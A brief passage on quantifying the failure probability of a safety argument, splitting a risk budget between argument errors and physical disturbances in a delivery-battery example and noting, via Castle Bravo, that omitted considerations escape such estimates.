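If the safety argument has 30 steps, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the first term is 0.3%. That leaves 0.7% for the second term, which allows a disturbance outside W in at most one delivery out of 14 billion. Independent checks of the argument can reduce the first term, and a sturdier battery casing or a stronger cooling system reduces the second by enlarging W.

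The 0.3% may be too low, though, because it covers only mistakes in the argument's existing steps. The Castle Bravo designers went wrong by leaving something out, and multiplying the error rates of existing steps doesn't estimate the chance of such an omission.
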